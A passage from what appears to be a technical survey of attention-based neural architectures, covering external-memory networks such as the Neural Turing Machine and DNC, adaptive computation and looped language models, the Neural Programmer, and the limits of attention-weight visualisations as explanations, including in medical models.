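Shifts move between neighbouring slots, so a model that relies on them has to store a sequence in neighbouring slots to read it back in order. The Neural Turing Machine also had no way to track which slots were free. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) introduced a successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), which kept the content match and the erase-and-add write but replaced shifts with two new mechanisms.

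The first is a table of temporal links, $L$, with one row and one column per slot. The entry $L[i,j]$ is close to 1 if slot $i$ was the next one written after slot $j$. If the controller wrote to slots 2, 4 and 1 in that order, multiplying a weight on slot 2 by $L$ moves it to slot 4, and multiplying again moves it to slot 1. Multiplying by the transpose of $L$ moves the weight backwards. The model can therefore recover the order of its writes wherever they are in memory.

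The other addition is a usage value between 0 and 1 for each slot. Writing to a slot raises its usage, and the controller can lower it after reading. New writes can then go to slots with low usage. In *Differentiable neural computers*, Wayne and Graves (2016) compare this to a computer freeing memory it no longer needs. The mechanism doesn't depend on the number of slots, so a DNC trained with a small memory can run with a larger one without retraining.

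Graves and colleagues tested the DNC on bAbI, a set of 20 types of artificial question about short stories. In one story, John is in the playground and picked up the football, and the model has to answer where the football is. A single DNC trained on all the types had a mean error of 3.8% and failed two types (more than 5% error). The best earlier model trained on all the types had a mean error of 7.5% and failed six. The DNC also did much better than the LSTM and the Neural Turing Machine.

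They also trained DNCs on random networks of labelled points and connections, then tested them without retraining on a map of part of the London Underground. Given a starting station and seven moves along named lines, the model followed the route with 98.8% accuracy. It found four-step shortest paths 55.3% of the time. On a family tree, it worked out four-step relations, such as a maternal great-uncle, with 81.8% accuracy. The best LSTM in an extensive search reached 37% on the first and easiest level of route-following after almost two million training examples.

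In another experiment, a DNC received several possible goals for rearranging a set of blocks, and only later a signal indicating which one to carry out. Graves and colleagues could decode the model's first move from its memory many steps before the model made it, and took this to mean that the model had stored a decision in advance. Decoding shows that the information was in memory, but to establish that the model relied on it, they would also need to change the stored content and see whether the move changed.

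### Unstable training

Graves and colleagues did not publish code for the Neural Turing Machine, and others struggled to reproduce it. In *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, Collier and Beel (2018) found seven open-source versions. Three had reports of gradients sometimes becoming NaN ("not a number"), which makes training fail. Others learned slowly or had no published learning speeds.

The formulas leave several choices open, including what the memory contains before the first write. Collier and Beel compared three options: a constant of 0.000001 in every entry, starting values learned in training, and random values. They trained each version ten times per task and compared the median learning curves. Networks with the constant learned fastest on all three tasks, but five of the seven open-source implementations used random values. The table shows how much longer each alternative took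 to approach zero error than a Neural Turing Machine with the constant start.

| Task | Learned start | Random start | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3.5 times | Not solved in time | 4–5 times |
| Repeat copy | 1.43 times | 1.35 times | 1.44 times |
| Associative recall | 1.15 times | 5.3 times | Not solved in time |

Starting the memory with random values probably causes trouble because keys can match meaningless vectors by chance. Collier and Beel's version trained without NaN failures, at about the speeds the 2014 paper reported, and they note that Google added it to TensorFlow in May 2019. But they tested it only on the same range of lengths as in training, so they confirmed that a Neural Turing Machine learns these tasks faster than an LSTM but didn't check the more striking result, copying sequences far longer than those in training.

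*Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness Control* (Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2019) traces three of the DNC's problems to its addressing. One is that cosine similarity compares the key with the whole slot, including the part the model is trying to retrieve. Suppose a slot has 16 entries: a tag with the value 1 and 15 data entries of 1 or −1. A key that contains only the tag has a similarity of 0.25 with this slot, because the data make the slot's vector four times as long as the tag alone would. With a key strength of 10 and 127 other slots at a similarity of 0, the tagged slot gets a weight of about 0.09, instead of the 0.99 it would get if the data were left out of the comparison.

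The second problem is that freeing a slot lowers its usage but leaves its content in place, so a later search can find the old entry as well as the new one. The third is that every write with spread-out weights adds noise to the temporal links, and this noise compounds with each step along them. When Csordás and Schmidhuber examined a model doing the repeat-copy task, it was mostly finding each vector by content instead of following the links.

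To fix these problems, they added a mask that restricts the comparison to chosen entries, wiped slots when they were freed, and sharpened the links. The original DNC could not solve a repeat-copy task with many repeats, but the model with wiping and sharpening solved it without error. The changes also cut the mean error on bAbI by 43%, although sharpening worsened performance on associative recall.

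### Cost that grows with the memory

As with other soft attention, the computation needed for each read or write grows in proportion to the number of slots. The DNC's link table grows faster because it has an entry for every pair of slots. It has 16,384 entries for 128 slots and more than 1.6 million for 1,280.

Using only a few slots per step would reduce computation, but Olah and Carter point out that the obvious way to choose slots by their content is to compare the key with every slot, which is the computation the method was meant to avoid.

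### Matrix memories and test-time updates

Many newer recurrent layers avoid a growing table by keeping a matrix of fixed size as their hidden state and writing to it with a simple rule. DeltaNet is one example. For each word, learned weights produce a key $k$, a value $v$ and a write strength $\eta$. If the rows of the matrix are $M(i)$, the layer first reads what the key currently retrieves, $r = \sum_j k(j)\,M(j)$, and then corrects it:

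$$M(i) \leftarrow M(i) + \eta\,k(i)\,(v - r)$$

When the key picks out a single row, DeltaNet's update is the blended write that Olah and Carter describe, with $\eta$ as the weight. For other keys, the Neural Turing Machine moves each slot towards the new value separately, whereas DeltaNet corrects the combined result of the read. If the key has length 1 and $\eta$ is 1, reading with the same key right after the write returns exactly $v$, even when the key is spread over many rows. In the earlier example, soft writing returned only 0.58 of the vector. The key's entries can be negative and needn't sum to 1, so they are not attention weights. The matrix memory in xLSTM, a 2024 revision of the LSTM, uses a related rule that lets old content fade and adds new content without first subtracting what the key retrieves.

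A fixed matrix keeps the computation per word constant, but it brings back the limit of the single summary vector in a milder form, since new entries start to interfere with old ones once the matrix is full. Test-time memory modules are designed to make better use of a fixed-size memory. In Titans, a design Google researchers published at the end of 2024, the memory is a small neural network whose weights keep changing while the model is in use. For each new key and value, the module takes a gradient step that makes the network better at producing that value from that key. If the small network is a single matrix and the step is a plain gradient step, this gives DeltaNet's rule.

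Some recent models combine recurrent memory with attention over a window of nearby words. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (Goo, Yun and Jung, 2026) cites earlier findings that wider attention windows can weaken long-term memory in xLSTM hybrids, and that training attention alongside a recurrent network can make the recurrent network worse on long sequences. This may be because attention solves the training examples directly, which leaves the recurrent part with less to learn.

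Their own study tests whether attention does less harm when applied to memory writes instead of stored states. The model has three layers, each of which stores its memory as a set of angles. At each step, a layer computes a proposed change to its angles. In the new version, attention reads the proposed changes from the current step and the previous 40, then adjusts the current one by at most 0.05 radians per angle before the layer applies it. The task is to keep a running total, modulo 5, of digits from 0 to 4, so guessing is right 20% of the time.

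Goo and colleagues trained their models on sequences of 1 to 40 digits, using seven random seeds, which set the starting weights and training examples. The table gives the mean accuracy at the last digit and the standard deviation across seeds. The baseline attends only to the current position and the five before it. The other two models add longer-range attention in the top layer.

| Model | 40 digits | 80 digits | 160 digits |
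|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98.8 ± 0.6 | 69.2 ± 22.4 | 33.3 ± 16.3 |
| Attention to writes | 99.2 ± 0.4 | 70.8 ± 8.3 | 30.7 ± 15.1 |
| Attention to states | 99.1 ± 1.2 | 74.8 ± 6.2 | 29.8 ± 14.6 |

At 80 digits, attention to writes hardly changed the average but reduced the variation between seeds. The worst run improved from 33% to 62%, while the best fell from 87% to 80%. Attention to states had a higher average and a smaller spread, so the benefit isn't specific to writes. All three models did badly at 160 digits and were close to guessing at 320.

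The case for attending to writes is stronger in the bottom layer, where Goo and colleagues compared three seeds. Attention to states reduced accuracy at 80 digits to 19%, no better than guessing, while attention to writes reached 63%, still below the baseline's 71% for the same seeds. The models also differ in size and in how far back they can reach, so the gap may not come only from what they attend to.

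Goo and colleagues then switched off the correction in the trained models. Switching it off in the bottom layer cut accuracy at 80 digits from 63% to 23%, but switching it off in the top layer only cut accuracy from 70.8% to 70.6%. Attention in the top layer may have helped during training, but a plot of its weights in the trained model would show a step that had almost no effect on accuracy.

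## Attention over computation steps and operations

The models described so far attend to stored vectors, such as an encoder's hidden states or the slots of a memory. Attention can also be applied to the computations a network might perform next. A standard recurrent network updates its hidden state once per input, however hard the input is. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) used attention to let a network learn how many steps to take for each input.

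### The halting rule

With Adaptive Computation Time (ACT), the network can update its hidden state several times before it moves on to the next input. Every inner step uses the same learned weights and receives the same input, plus a flag that marks the first step, so the network can tell a new input from another step on the old one. After inner step $n$, a halting unit reads the hidden state $h_n$ and outputs a halting value between 0 and 1:

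$$u_n = \sigma(w \cdot h_n + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. The network adds up the halting values and stops at the first step $N$ where the total reaches $1 - \epsilon$. Graves set $\epsilon$ to 0.01. Without $\epsilon$, the network could never stop after one step, because a sigmoid never reaches 1.

Each step before the last gets its halting value as its weight. The last step gets the remainder, which is whatever is left of a total of 1:

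$$R = 1 - \sum_{n<N} u_n$$

Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running totals are 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3, so the network stops after the fourth step, when the total first reaches the threshold of 0.99. The weights are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, where the last is the remainder, 1 − 0.9. The network passes on the weighted average of the four hidden states. The fourth halting value only stops the network, so any value from 0.09 upwards would have given the same weights.

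Without a penalty, the network would tend to take as many steps as it could, so Graves added one. The ponder cost of an input is the number of steps plus the remainder, $N + R$, or 4.1 in the example. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus $\tau$ times the total ponder cost of all the inputs, where $\tau$ is a time penalty.

### Why the step count passes no gradient

The step count changes only in whole-number jumps, so it gives training no useful gradient. Graves therefore treated $N$ as a constant and let the gradient pass only through the remainder, which falls by as much as any earlier halting value rises. Reducing the remainder raises those earlier values, and eventually their sum reaches the threshold a step sooner. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016), which applied ACT to image recognition, describes the ponder cost as an upper bound on the step count,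 with a gradient almost everywhere.

The exceptions are the points where the step count changes. In the example, raising the third halting value from 0.5 towards 0.59 lowers the ponder cost gradually from 4.1 to 4.01. At 0.59, the total reaches 0.99 after three steps, the remainder becomes 0.6, and the cost jumps down to 3.6. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) plots a jump of this kind. An earlier version of Graves's paper described the cost as smooth, and he thanked Olah, among others, for pointing out the error.

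For the steps before the last, the full gradient resembles the one for attention in translation. If $g$ is the gradient of the prediction loss at the averaged state, the gradient at halting value $n$ is

$$(h_n - h_N)\cdot g - \tau$$

Training here compares each step with the final one, rather than with the current average as in translation, because any weight a step gains is taken from the remainder, which is the final step's weight. The time penalty pushes up the halting value of every step before the final one by the same amount. If $\tau$ is large, this push outweighs the benefit of further steps and the network stops after one. If $\tau$ is tiny, the network may keep computing for very little gain. Graves found the results quite sensitive to $\tau$ and saw no obvious way to choose it, so he trained 20 networks for each of several dozen values.

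He also describes a version that penalised the average number of steps under the halting weights instead of the number taken. The trained networks kept the penalty low without saving any computation. They gave nearly all the weight to the first step but continued to a last step, whose vector was large enough to dominate the average. In these networks, a step's weight was therefore a poor guide to its influence on the output. With weights of 0.98 and 0.02, for example, a last vector 100 times as long as the first contributes about twice as much.

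### Parity and text

In Graves's parity task, the network received 64 numbers at once. Between 1 and 64 of them were set to 1 or −1 and the rest to 0, and the network had to tell whether the number of 1s was odd. Without adaptive computation time (ACT), a simple recurrent network with 128 units got almost 40% of cases wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the mean error was below 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of non-zero entries.

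ACT also helped on other artificial tasks. When the network had to apply up to ten logic operations per input, the share of sequences with a mistake fell from about 20% to almost zero. When it had to sort up to 15 numbers, the share fell from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks needed roughly nine times as much computation. Graves compared ACT with networks that took one step per input, but not with networks that always took ten, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the number of steps and how much from having more of them.

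Graves trained LSTMs with 1,500 cells to predict the next character in Wikipedia text. Their error was about the same with and without ACT, and the networks with ACT took far fewer steps per input than on the artificial tasks. They took more steps at spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. They took no extra steps on random ID numbers, which are hard to predict however long the network computes. Graves plotted the step counts along the text and suggested that they could help find boundaries in other kinds of data.

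### From PonderNet to looped language models

The Universal Transformer (2019) applies one set of Transformer layers repeatedly instead of stacking different ones, and it adopts ACT's halting rule. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) summarises the Universal Transformer's training as a halting-weighted average of all steps plus a ponder cost. *AdaLoop* (2026) presents an audio language model that makes at most eight passes and still uses ACT's weighted average and remainder. Its halting unit also reads the user's question, so the model can learn to make fewer passes to identify a language than to compare pitches.

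*PonderNet* (2021) redefined the halting value as the probability $\lambda_n$ of stopping at step $n$ if the network has not stopped already. The weight of a step is then

$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{m<n} (1 - \lambda_m)$$

With halting values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and a limit of four steps, the weights are 0.1, 0.27, 0.315 and 0.315, since the last step gets the remaining probability. PonderNet also produces an output at every step and averages the losses of these outputs, whereas ACT averages the outputs. Each of PonderNet's outputs therefore has to be good on its own.

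Looped language models, also called recurrent-depth models, send each token (a word or part of a word) through the same block of layers several times. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) reported that running more loops after training greatly improved results on reasoning tasks, and that the hidden state settled faster in some contexts than in others. The evidence comes from one large model, which the paper calls a proof of concept.

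Ouro, another family of looped models from 2025, runs up to four loops and has a PonderNet-style halting gate. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes Ouro's two training stages. In the first, the model and the gate learn together, with an extra loss term that keeps the stopping probabilities spread over all the loops. In the second, the model's weights stay fixed while the gate learns from how much one more loop would reduce the loss. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) measured how much computation the gate saves in the 1.4-billion-parameter version on sets of multiple-choice questions.

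| Questions | Accuracy, four loops | Accuracy with gate | Average loops with gate | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 84.0% | 82.4% | 2.53 | 1.58 times |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.2% | 59.5% | 2.65 | 1.51 times |
| OpenBookQA | 43.0% | 42.0% | 2.80 | 1.43 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.6% | 75.1% | 3.23 | 1.24 times |

The gate skipped between 19% and 37% of the loops, and scores fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points. But a trained gate may not be needed. Popescu and colleagues also tried simple rules, such as stopping when the model is confident or when its hidden state stops changing. Across two model sizes and six sets of questions, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of the twelve cases and used fewer loops in seven. Several of the differences were small, and each came from a single run. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) raises the question of whether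 the better method depends on how researchers choose the stopping threshold, which they usually treat as a detail.

Popescu and colleagues found a likely reason for the gates' weakness by training small models on modular arithmetic. During training, the gate's probabilities also determine how much each loop's loss counts, so a loop with a low probability gets little training. When they replaced these probabilities with fixed weights that favoured early loops, and then stopped each example once the model was confident, the models reached 99% accuracy with about 1.5 loops on average. Models trained with a gate and the same bias toward early loops needed 2.8 to 3.6 loops to reach 95% and never reached 98%. A new gate worked well when trained on a fixed-weight model but brought no improvement on a model that had been trained with a gate, so the problem was in the hidden states rather than in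 the gate that used them.

### Predicted steps and actual steps

Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained looped models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and a limit of eight loops. Some were mixture models, which average the hidden states of all the loops, much as ACT does. Their halting units predicted that a token needed fewer than four loops on average. But under the usual rule of stopping a token once its stopping probabilities add up to 90%, the models ran between 7.6 and 7.9 loops.

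The four-step example above shows how this can happen. Weights of 0.1, 0.27, 0.315 and 0.315 average 2.8 steps, but they total only 0.685 after three steps, so the rule runs all four. Stopping earlier didn't help, because the mixture models had never learned to predict from the state at a single loop. When Wu and colleagues ran all eight loops but used only the last state instead of the average, the loss rose by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, which is most of the 0.24-bit gap between their smallest and largest models.

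They also trained models with PonderNet's averaged losses and a strong penalty that favoured early stops, and these models did stop early. The table compares the two kinds at 370 million parameters, with a stopping threshold of 90% for the mixture model and 30% for the model trained with PonderNet's losses.

| Training | Loops predicted | Loops run per token | Loops run per batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
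| Averaged states | 3.74 | 7.76 | 8.0 |
| Averaged losses | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 |

The last column matters in practice because a server generates many texts together, and each pass continues until its slowest token has stopped. When loops were counted per token, the models with averaged losses beat a model without a halting unit by about 0.02 bits per byte for the same number of loops. Most of that advantage disappeared when loops were counted per batch.

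Wu and colleagues also tested whether choosing the number of steps for each input helps, a question that Graves's experiments left open. They kept the numbers of loops that a 140-million-parameter model had chosen but assigned them to tokens at random. The model lost about two-fifths of its advantage, so the choice had helped somewhat. But a model trained to always run about three loops did just as well. Running eight loops instead of three improved the loss by only about 0.02 bits per byte, which left little room for any halting rule to improve it. These results are for predicting ordinary text, and extra loops may help more on reasoning problems.

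### The Neural Programmer

Attention can also choose between operations. *Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever, 2015) describes a model that answers questions about tables by combining ready-made operations. One recurrent network processes the question and another keeps track of the choices made so far. At each of four steps, the model computes separate attention weights over nine operations and over the table's columns. The operations include summing a column, counting rows, and selecting rows whose entry in a column is greater than a number in the question.

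An example is a table of three rows with the question "What is the sum of column B over the rows where column A is above 50?"

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 60 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 20 | 7 |
| Row 3 | 80 | 4 |

A correct program selects rows 1 and 3 and then sums column B, which gives 9. The program needs only two steps and the model has four, so the model can fill the first two with "reset", an operation that selects every row.

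During training, the model runs every operation on every column and blends the results. Suppose that at the third step it puts a weight of 0.8 on "greater" and 0.2 on "reset", with all the column weight on A. Rows 1 and 3 pass the comparison and get the value 1, while row 2 gets 0.2 from "reset" alone. At the fourth step, suppose the model puts all the operation weight on "sum", with 0.9 on column B and 0.1 on column A. The sum of B is $5 + 0.2 \times 7 + 4 = 10.4$ and the sum of A is $60 + 0.2 \times 20 + 80 = 144$, so the answer is

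$$0.9 \times 10.4 + 0.1 \times 144 = 23.76$$

Column A has a tenth of the weight but supplies 14.4 of the 23.76. Because the answer is too high, the gradient shifts weight from "reset" to "greater" at the third step and from column A to column B at the fourth. The training data contain only questions, tables and answers, so nobody has to write the correct programs. After training, the model uses only the operation and the column with the largest weights at each step, which in this example gives exactly 9.

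Neelakantan and colleagues trained on 50,000 computer-generated examples for each version of the task.

| Task | Question templates in the test | Seen in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 column | 23 | 100% | 100.0% |
| 5 columns | 1,231 | 98.62% | 99.11% |
| 10 columns | 7,900 | 62.44% | 99.13% |
| 5 columns, varied wording | 24,000 | 31.31% | 88.99% |
| 5 columns, some with text | 14,600 | 31.02% | 98.03% |

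The Neural Programmer could answer many kinds of question it had not seen in training. On an easier version with one short column, LSTMs with and without attention reached about 80% accuracy at best, and this fell to 30% when the test used larger numbers. The Neural Programmer got every question right. Part of its advantage came from its built-in "sum" operation, which works for numbers of any size, while the LSTMs had to learn addition from examples. The questions also came from a fixed grammar, so these results are weak evidence of how the model would handle questions that people write.

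### Learning from example programs

Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a model on complete records of how programs run. Their model is an LSTM that calls one program at a time. To choose the next program, it outputs a key, compares it with the stored key of every program, and takes the best match. The chosen program can call others, and a separate output determines when each program ends. Picking the best match has no useful gradient, but the training records contain the correct next call, so the model can learn to predict each call directly.

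These records hold much more information than answers do. Reed and de Freitas needed only 8 examples to train their model to sort lists of 20 single-digit numbers with nearly perfect accuracy, while an LSTM without subprograms needed more than 250. When they trained both on lists of up to 20 numbers, their model could sort lists of nearly 60, but the LSTM failed beyond 25. A model that learned addition from numbers of up to 20 digits added numbers of 3,000 digits without error. But someone has to know the algorithm already to write the examples.

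Both approaches have successors. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) cites the Neural Programmer-Interpreter as a forerunner of language models trained on records of running code. One of these, Code World Model (2025), learned from more than 120 million Python functions. The model in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) is closer to the Neural Programmer. It represents a program as a series of learned vectors, which a recurrent network executes one at a time, so gradients can pass through the whole run.

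### Merging the branches or sampling one

Olah and Carter considered soft selection easier than reinforcement learning because it follows every branch at once and merges the results. In the Neural Programmer, four operations act on a single column and the other five don't, so a table with ten columns allows 45 actions per step and about 4.1 million four-step programs. A learner that tries one program at a time would at first rarely find a correct one. Soft selection computes all 45 actions at each step and merges their results before the next, for a total of 180 per question, and training uses the gradient to adjust the weight on each action.

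Attention over operations only works if every operation can accept blended inputs and has a gradient. A sum over partly selected rows meets both conditions, but many useful actions, such as sending a message, can't be partly carried out. The model must also compute every option during training. This takes little computation for 45 small table operations, but would take far more if each were a call to a large program. ACT saves computation by not running any steps after it halts, so its gradient carries no direct information about what a further step would have produced.

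Merging can also fail when two choices are each correct but their average is not. Suppose a question asks for rows where column A is above 50 and column C is below 20. The Neural Programmer can select on A and C in either order, then use "and" to keep the rows that passed both tests. If it gives each order half the weight, then at both steps "greater" and "lesser" each get a weight of 0.5, and so do columns A and C. Because the model weights operations and columns separately, it also partly applies the two wrong pairings, selecting rows where C is above 50 or A is below 20.

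A row with 60 in A and 10 in C meets both conditions, and a row with 10 in A and 60 in C meets neither, but both get a value of 0.5. The "and" operation takes the smaller of a row's two values, so the rows stay tied. Taking the largest weights wouldn't reliably help, since that could pair "greater" with column C. If the weights lean slightly towards one order, the correct row's value becomes larger than the other's, so training can move away from the tie. Such ties may be one reason the model learned much better when Neelakantan and colleagues added random noise to its gradients.

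Graves recognised that ACT makes a similar assumption, that the average of two hidden states represents something between them. He thought this was reasonable partly because training tends to put all the weight on one step, which leaves nothing to average. But the mixture models of Wu and colleagues lost accuracy when they had to predict from a single state. They had learned to use the blend of states, so their weights did not represent a choice of when to stop. The Neural Programmer could switch to single choices after training, probably because a blend of operations rarely gives the exact answer on many different tables.

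Averaging the losses, as PonderNet does, avoids the problem because the model never has to use a blended output. The average is exactly the expected loss that reinforcement learning would estimate by sampling. But computing it requires a separate output for every path. That is practical for a looped model, which has at most eight stopping points, but not for the Neural Programmer's 4.1 million programs.

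## How attention weights are drawn, and why the pictures were read as explanations

Soft selection produces a set of weights at every step. Researchers usually draw these weights as heatmaps, which colour words, image regions or table cells by weight. Every kind of drawing leaves out part of the computation behind the output, which matters when readers take the picture as an explanation.

### Alignment matrices

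Bahdanau and colleagues drew the weights of their translation model as a grid, with a column for each English source word and a row for each French word the model produced. Each square shows one weight in grey, from black for 0 to white for 1. A row contains the weights from one decoder step, so its values add up to 1. They published four grids, one for an arbitrary sentence and three for sentences picked at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words. Random picks are fairer than chosen successes, but these grids give little evidence about long sentences, where attention helped most.

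Most of the bright squares lie along the diagonal, because English and French mostly share word order. But "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", with the words reversed. In the grid, the largest weight for "zone" is on "Area", and it moves back one English word for each of the next two French words.

The grid shows how much weight each hidden state got, but not what the state contained or how the decoder used the weighted average. The decoder also uses the last word it wrote and its own previous hidden state, and neither of these has a column. When the model writes "européenne" after "zone économique", the French words may have contributed as much to the choice as the English ones. The row wouldn't show this, because its weights must add up to 1 however little the source sentence mattered.

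Small weights are also hard to see on this scale. Suppose one source word has a weight of 0.4 and twenty others have 0.03 each. The row looks like a single grey square on a nearly black background, although the dark squares together make up 60% of the weight.

### Image overlays

Xu and colleagues drew the attention weights for each word of a caption as patches of white over the photograph. The photograph is 224 by 224 pixels, but the model computes only a 14 by 14 grid of weights for each word. They enlarged the grid so that each weight covered a block of 16 by 16 pixels, then blurred the blocks with a Gaussian filter. The model computed nothing finer than the 196 weights in the grid, but the blurring turns them into smooth patches that can seem to follow the outline of a dog or a frisbee.

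A block also doesn't reliably show what its vector describes. The receptive field of a cell is the part of the image that can affect its vector. Each convolutional layer of an image-recognition network combines neighbouring positions, so the receptive field grows with every layer. Xu and colleagues note that the receptive fields of their cells overlap heavily. Counting the layers of the 19-layer network they used gives a field 252 pixels wide, wider than the whole image, although pixels near the middle usually have the largest effect. A white patch on a dog shows that the model used the vector at that position, but that vector may also contain information about a ball on the other side of the picture.

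The overlay also leaves out a gate in the soft attention model. The decoder multiplies the weighted average by a value $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which it computes from its previous hidden state:

$$c = \beta \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector for cell $j$. If the gate is 0.05, the average passed to the decoder is a twentieth of its full size. The overlay doesn't change, because it shows only the weights $\alpha_j$, which still add up to 1. A word such as "of" could therefore have a bright patch even if the model produced it almost entirely from the previous words.

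Information from the image can also bypass attention. The LSTM's starting state comes from the plain average of all 196 vectors, and no overlay shows this route. Xu and colleagues also trained the soft model with a penalty that encouraged it to cover every part of the image equally over the course of a caption. They found that the penalty improved BLEU and led to richer descriptions. A region can therefore turn white partly because of the penalty, whether or not the current word depended on that region.

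### Highlighted text and colour scales

A text classifier usually computes one set of weights for the whole text, so the simplest picture is the text itself with each word shaded by its weight. The model in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) has one level of attention over the words in each sentence and another over the sentences in a document, so the paper's pictures show word weights in blue and sentence weights in red.

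When a model has attention over both words and sentences, a word's share of the document is its own weight times its sentence's weight. A word with a weight of 0.5 in a sentence with a weight of 0.04 has a share of 0.02. To keep such words visible, Yang and colleagues multiplied the word's weight by the square root of the sentence's weight. This gives 0.1, so the picture would show the word at five times its share.

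The choice of colour scale can matter even more. Many programs stretch the scale for each text, so that the largest weight gets the full colour and the smallest gets none. Suppose that in a 50-word review, 49 words have a weight of 0.0198 and one has 0.0298. On the stretched scale, that one word gets the full colour and the others get none, although it has less than 3% of the total weight. On the fixed scale that Bahdanau and colleagues used, the whole review would look blank. Without the numbers, a reader can't tell the stretched picture from one in which the weights are truly concentrated.

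Highlights also don't show which label a word favoured. Attention weights are never negative, so a strongly shaded "good" in "the acting was not good" could have pushed the classifier towards a positive or a negative label.

### Memory traces, step counts and interactive diagrams

Attention in a network with an external memory is usually drawn as a trace, with memory slots on one axis and time on the other. Olah and Carter show one for the repeat-copy task, with separate marks for reads and writes. The trace doesn't show what the slots contain or what the controller erases and adds. It also shows only the final weights, so a slot the controller found by content looks the same as one it reached by shifting from the previous slot.

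Memory traces nevertheless led to one of the better-tested interpretations of attention weights. Graves and colleagues inferred from the traces that the Neural Turing Machine had learned a copying program. Such a program fits both the machine's success on longer sequences and its failure once it ran out of memory slots.

Plots of ponder time, such as the ones Graves made for Wikipedia text, are simpler still. They show how many steps the network took at each character, but not how it divided its weight among those steps. Even when the network takes many steps, nearly all of the output may come from the first one.

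The Distill essay turned some of these pictures into interactive diagrams. One, which Olah and Carter derived from a grid by Bahdanau and colleagues, has a row of encoder units marked A and a row of decoder units marked B. Each unit carries a single English or French word, such as "Area" or "zone". Another links the letters of "how much would a woodchuck chuck" to a recording.

These labels make the diagrams easy to follow, but they simplify what the network attends to. The unit labelled "Area" represents a hidden state, which in a bidirectional encoder depends on every word in the sentence. The column headings of an alignment matrix and the highlighted words in a review simplify in the same way. All of these pictures show a hidden state's weight next to one word, without showing how much of the state came from other words.

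### The case for reading the weights as explanations

Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight reflects how important a hidden state is in producing the next word, and they offered their grids as "an intuitive way to inspect" the alignment between the two sentences. Xu and colleagues likewise presented their overlays as a way to see what the model was using.

Attention weights are part of the model's computation. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, distinguish explanations built into a model from post-hoc ones, which another program produces after the model has finished. LIME, a well-known post-hoc method, changes the input many times and records how the output responds. Attention weights don't have to be reconstructed this way, because the model multiplies its hidden states by them. If a state's weight is exactly 0,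 nothing from that state enters the context vector. Training also adjusts the weights to improve the output, which is some reason to expect larger weights on useful states.

Attention weights also require no extra computation, because the model produces them in the same run as its prediction. To measure the effect of removing each word from a 50-word text, a researcher has to run the model 50 more times.

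In translation, the weights could be checked against known word correspondences. The model of Bahdanau and colleagues was not given the correspondence between "zone" and "Area", yet the grid of its weights paired them correctly. This suggested that the model had learned something real about the two languages and that the weights showed what it had learned.

Xu and colleagues also published wrong captions with the overlays for particular words, and argued that the overlays give an idea of why the model went wrong. One caption describes "a woman holding a clock in her hand", while their hard attention model described a donut for the same image. If the white patch for "clock" covers the object in her hand, the model probably mistook that object for a clock. If the patch covers the background, the word may have another source, such as the phrases that often follow "holding a" in the training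 captions.

This is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but Xu and colleagues didn't test it. They could have covered the white region and checked whether the word "clock" disappeared from the caption. They also relied on a few example images, so their results don't show how often an overlay points to the right cause.

### Explanations for medical records

Using attention weights as explanations was especially appealing in medicine, where a doctor may need a reason to trust a prediction. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the later debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, lists two medical models among the early uses.

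One was RETAIN, which Choi, Bahadori and colleagues introduced in 2016 to predict heart failure from a patient's past visits. Each visit is a list of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, and each code has a learned vector. Two recurrent networks read the visits in reverse order. One produces an attention weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit $j$, and the other produces a vector $\beta_j$ that scales the entries of the visit's vector up or down. RETAIN then averages the scaled visit vectors themselves, not the hidden states of the recurrent networks. The contribution of code $k$ at visit $j$ to the final score is therefore

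$$\alpha_j\, w \cdot (\beta_j \odot m_k)$$

where $m_k$ is the code's vector and $w$ contains the output weights. These contributions add up exactly to the score, apart from a constant. They can also be negative, so a visit with a large attention weight may contain codes that lower the predicted risk.

RETAIN's contributions are a better basis for explanation than the attention weights alone, because they include everything the model does after attention. But calculating them holds $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ fixed, even though the recurrent networks compute those from other visits as well. Deleting one code from the record could change the weights on many visits, so the effect on the prediction may differ from the code's contribution.

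The other model, from *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018), assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital notes using a convolutional network with separate attention weights for each code. For each predicted code, the researchers extracted the short phrase with the largest weight, and a physician rated whether it was informative about that code. The physician also rated phrases from several other methods.

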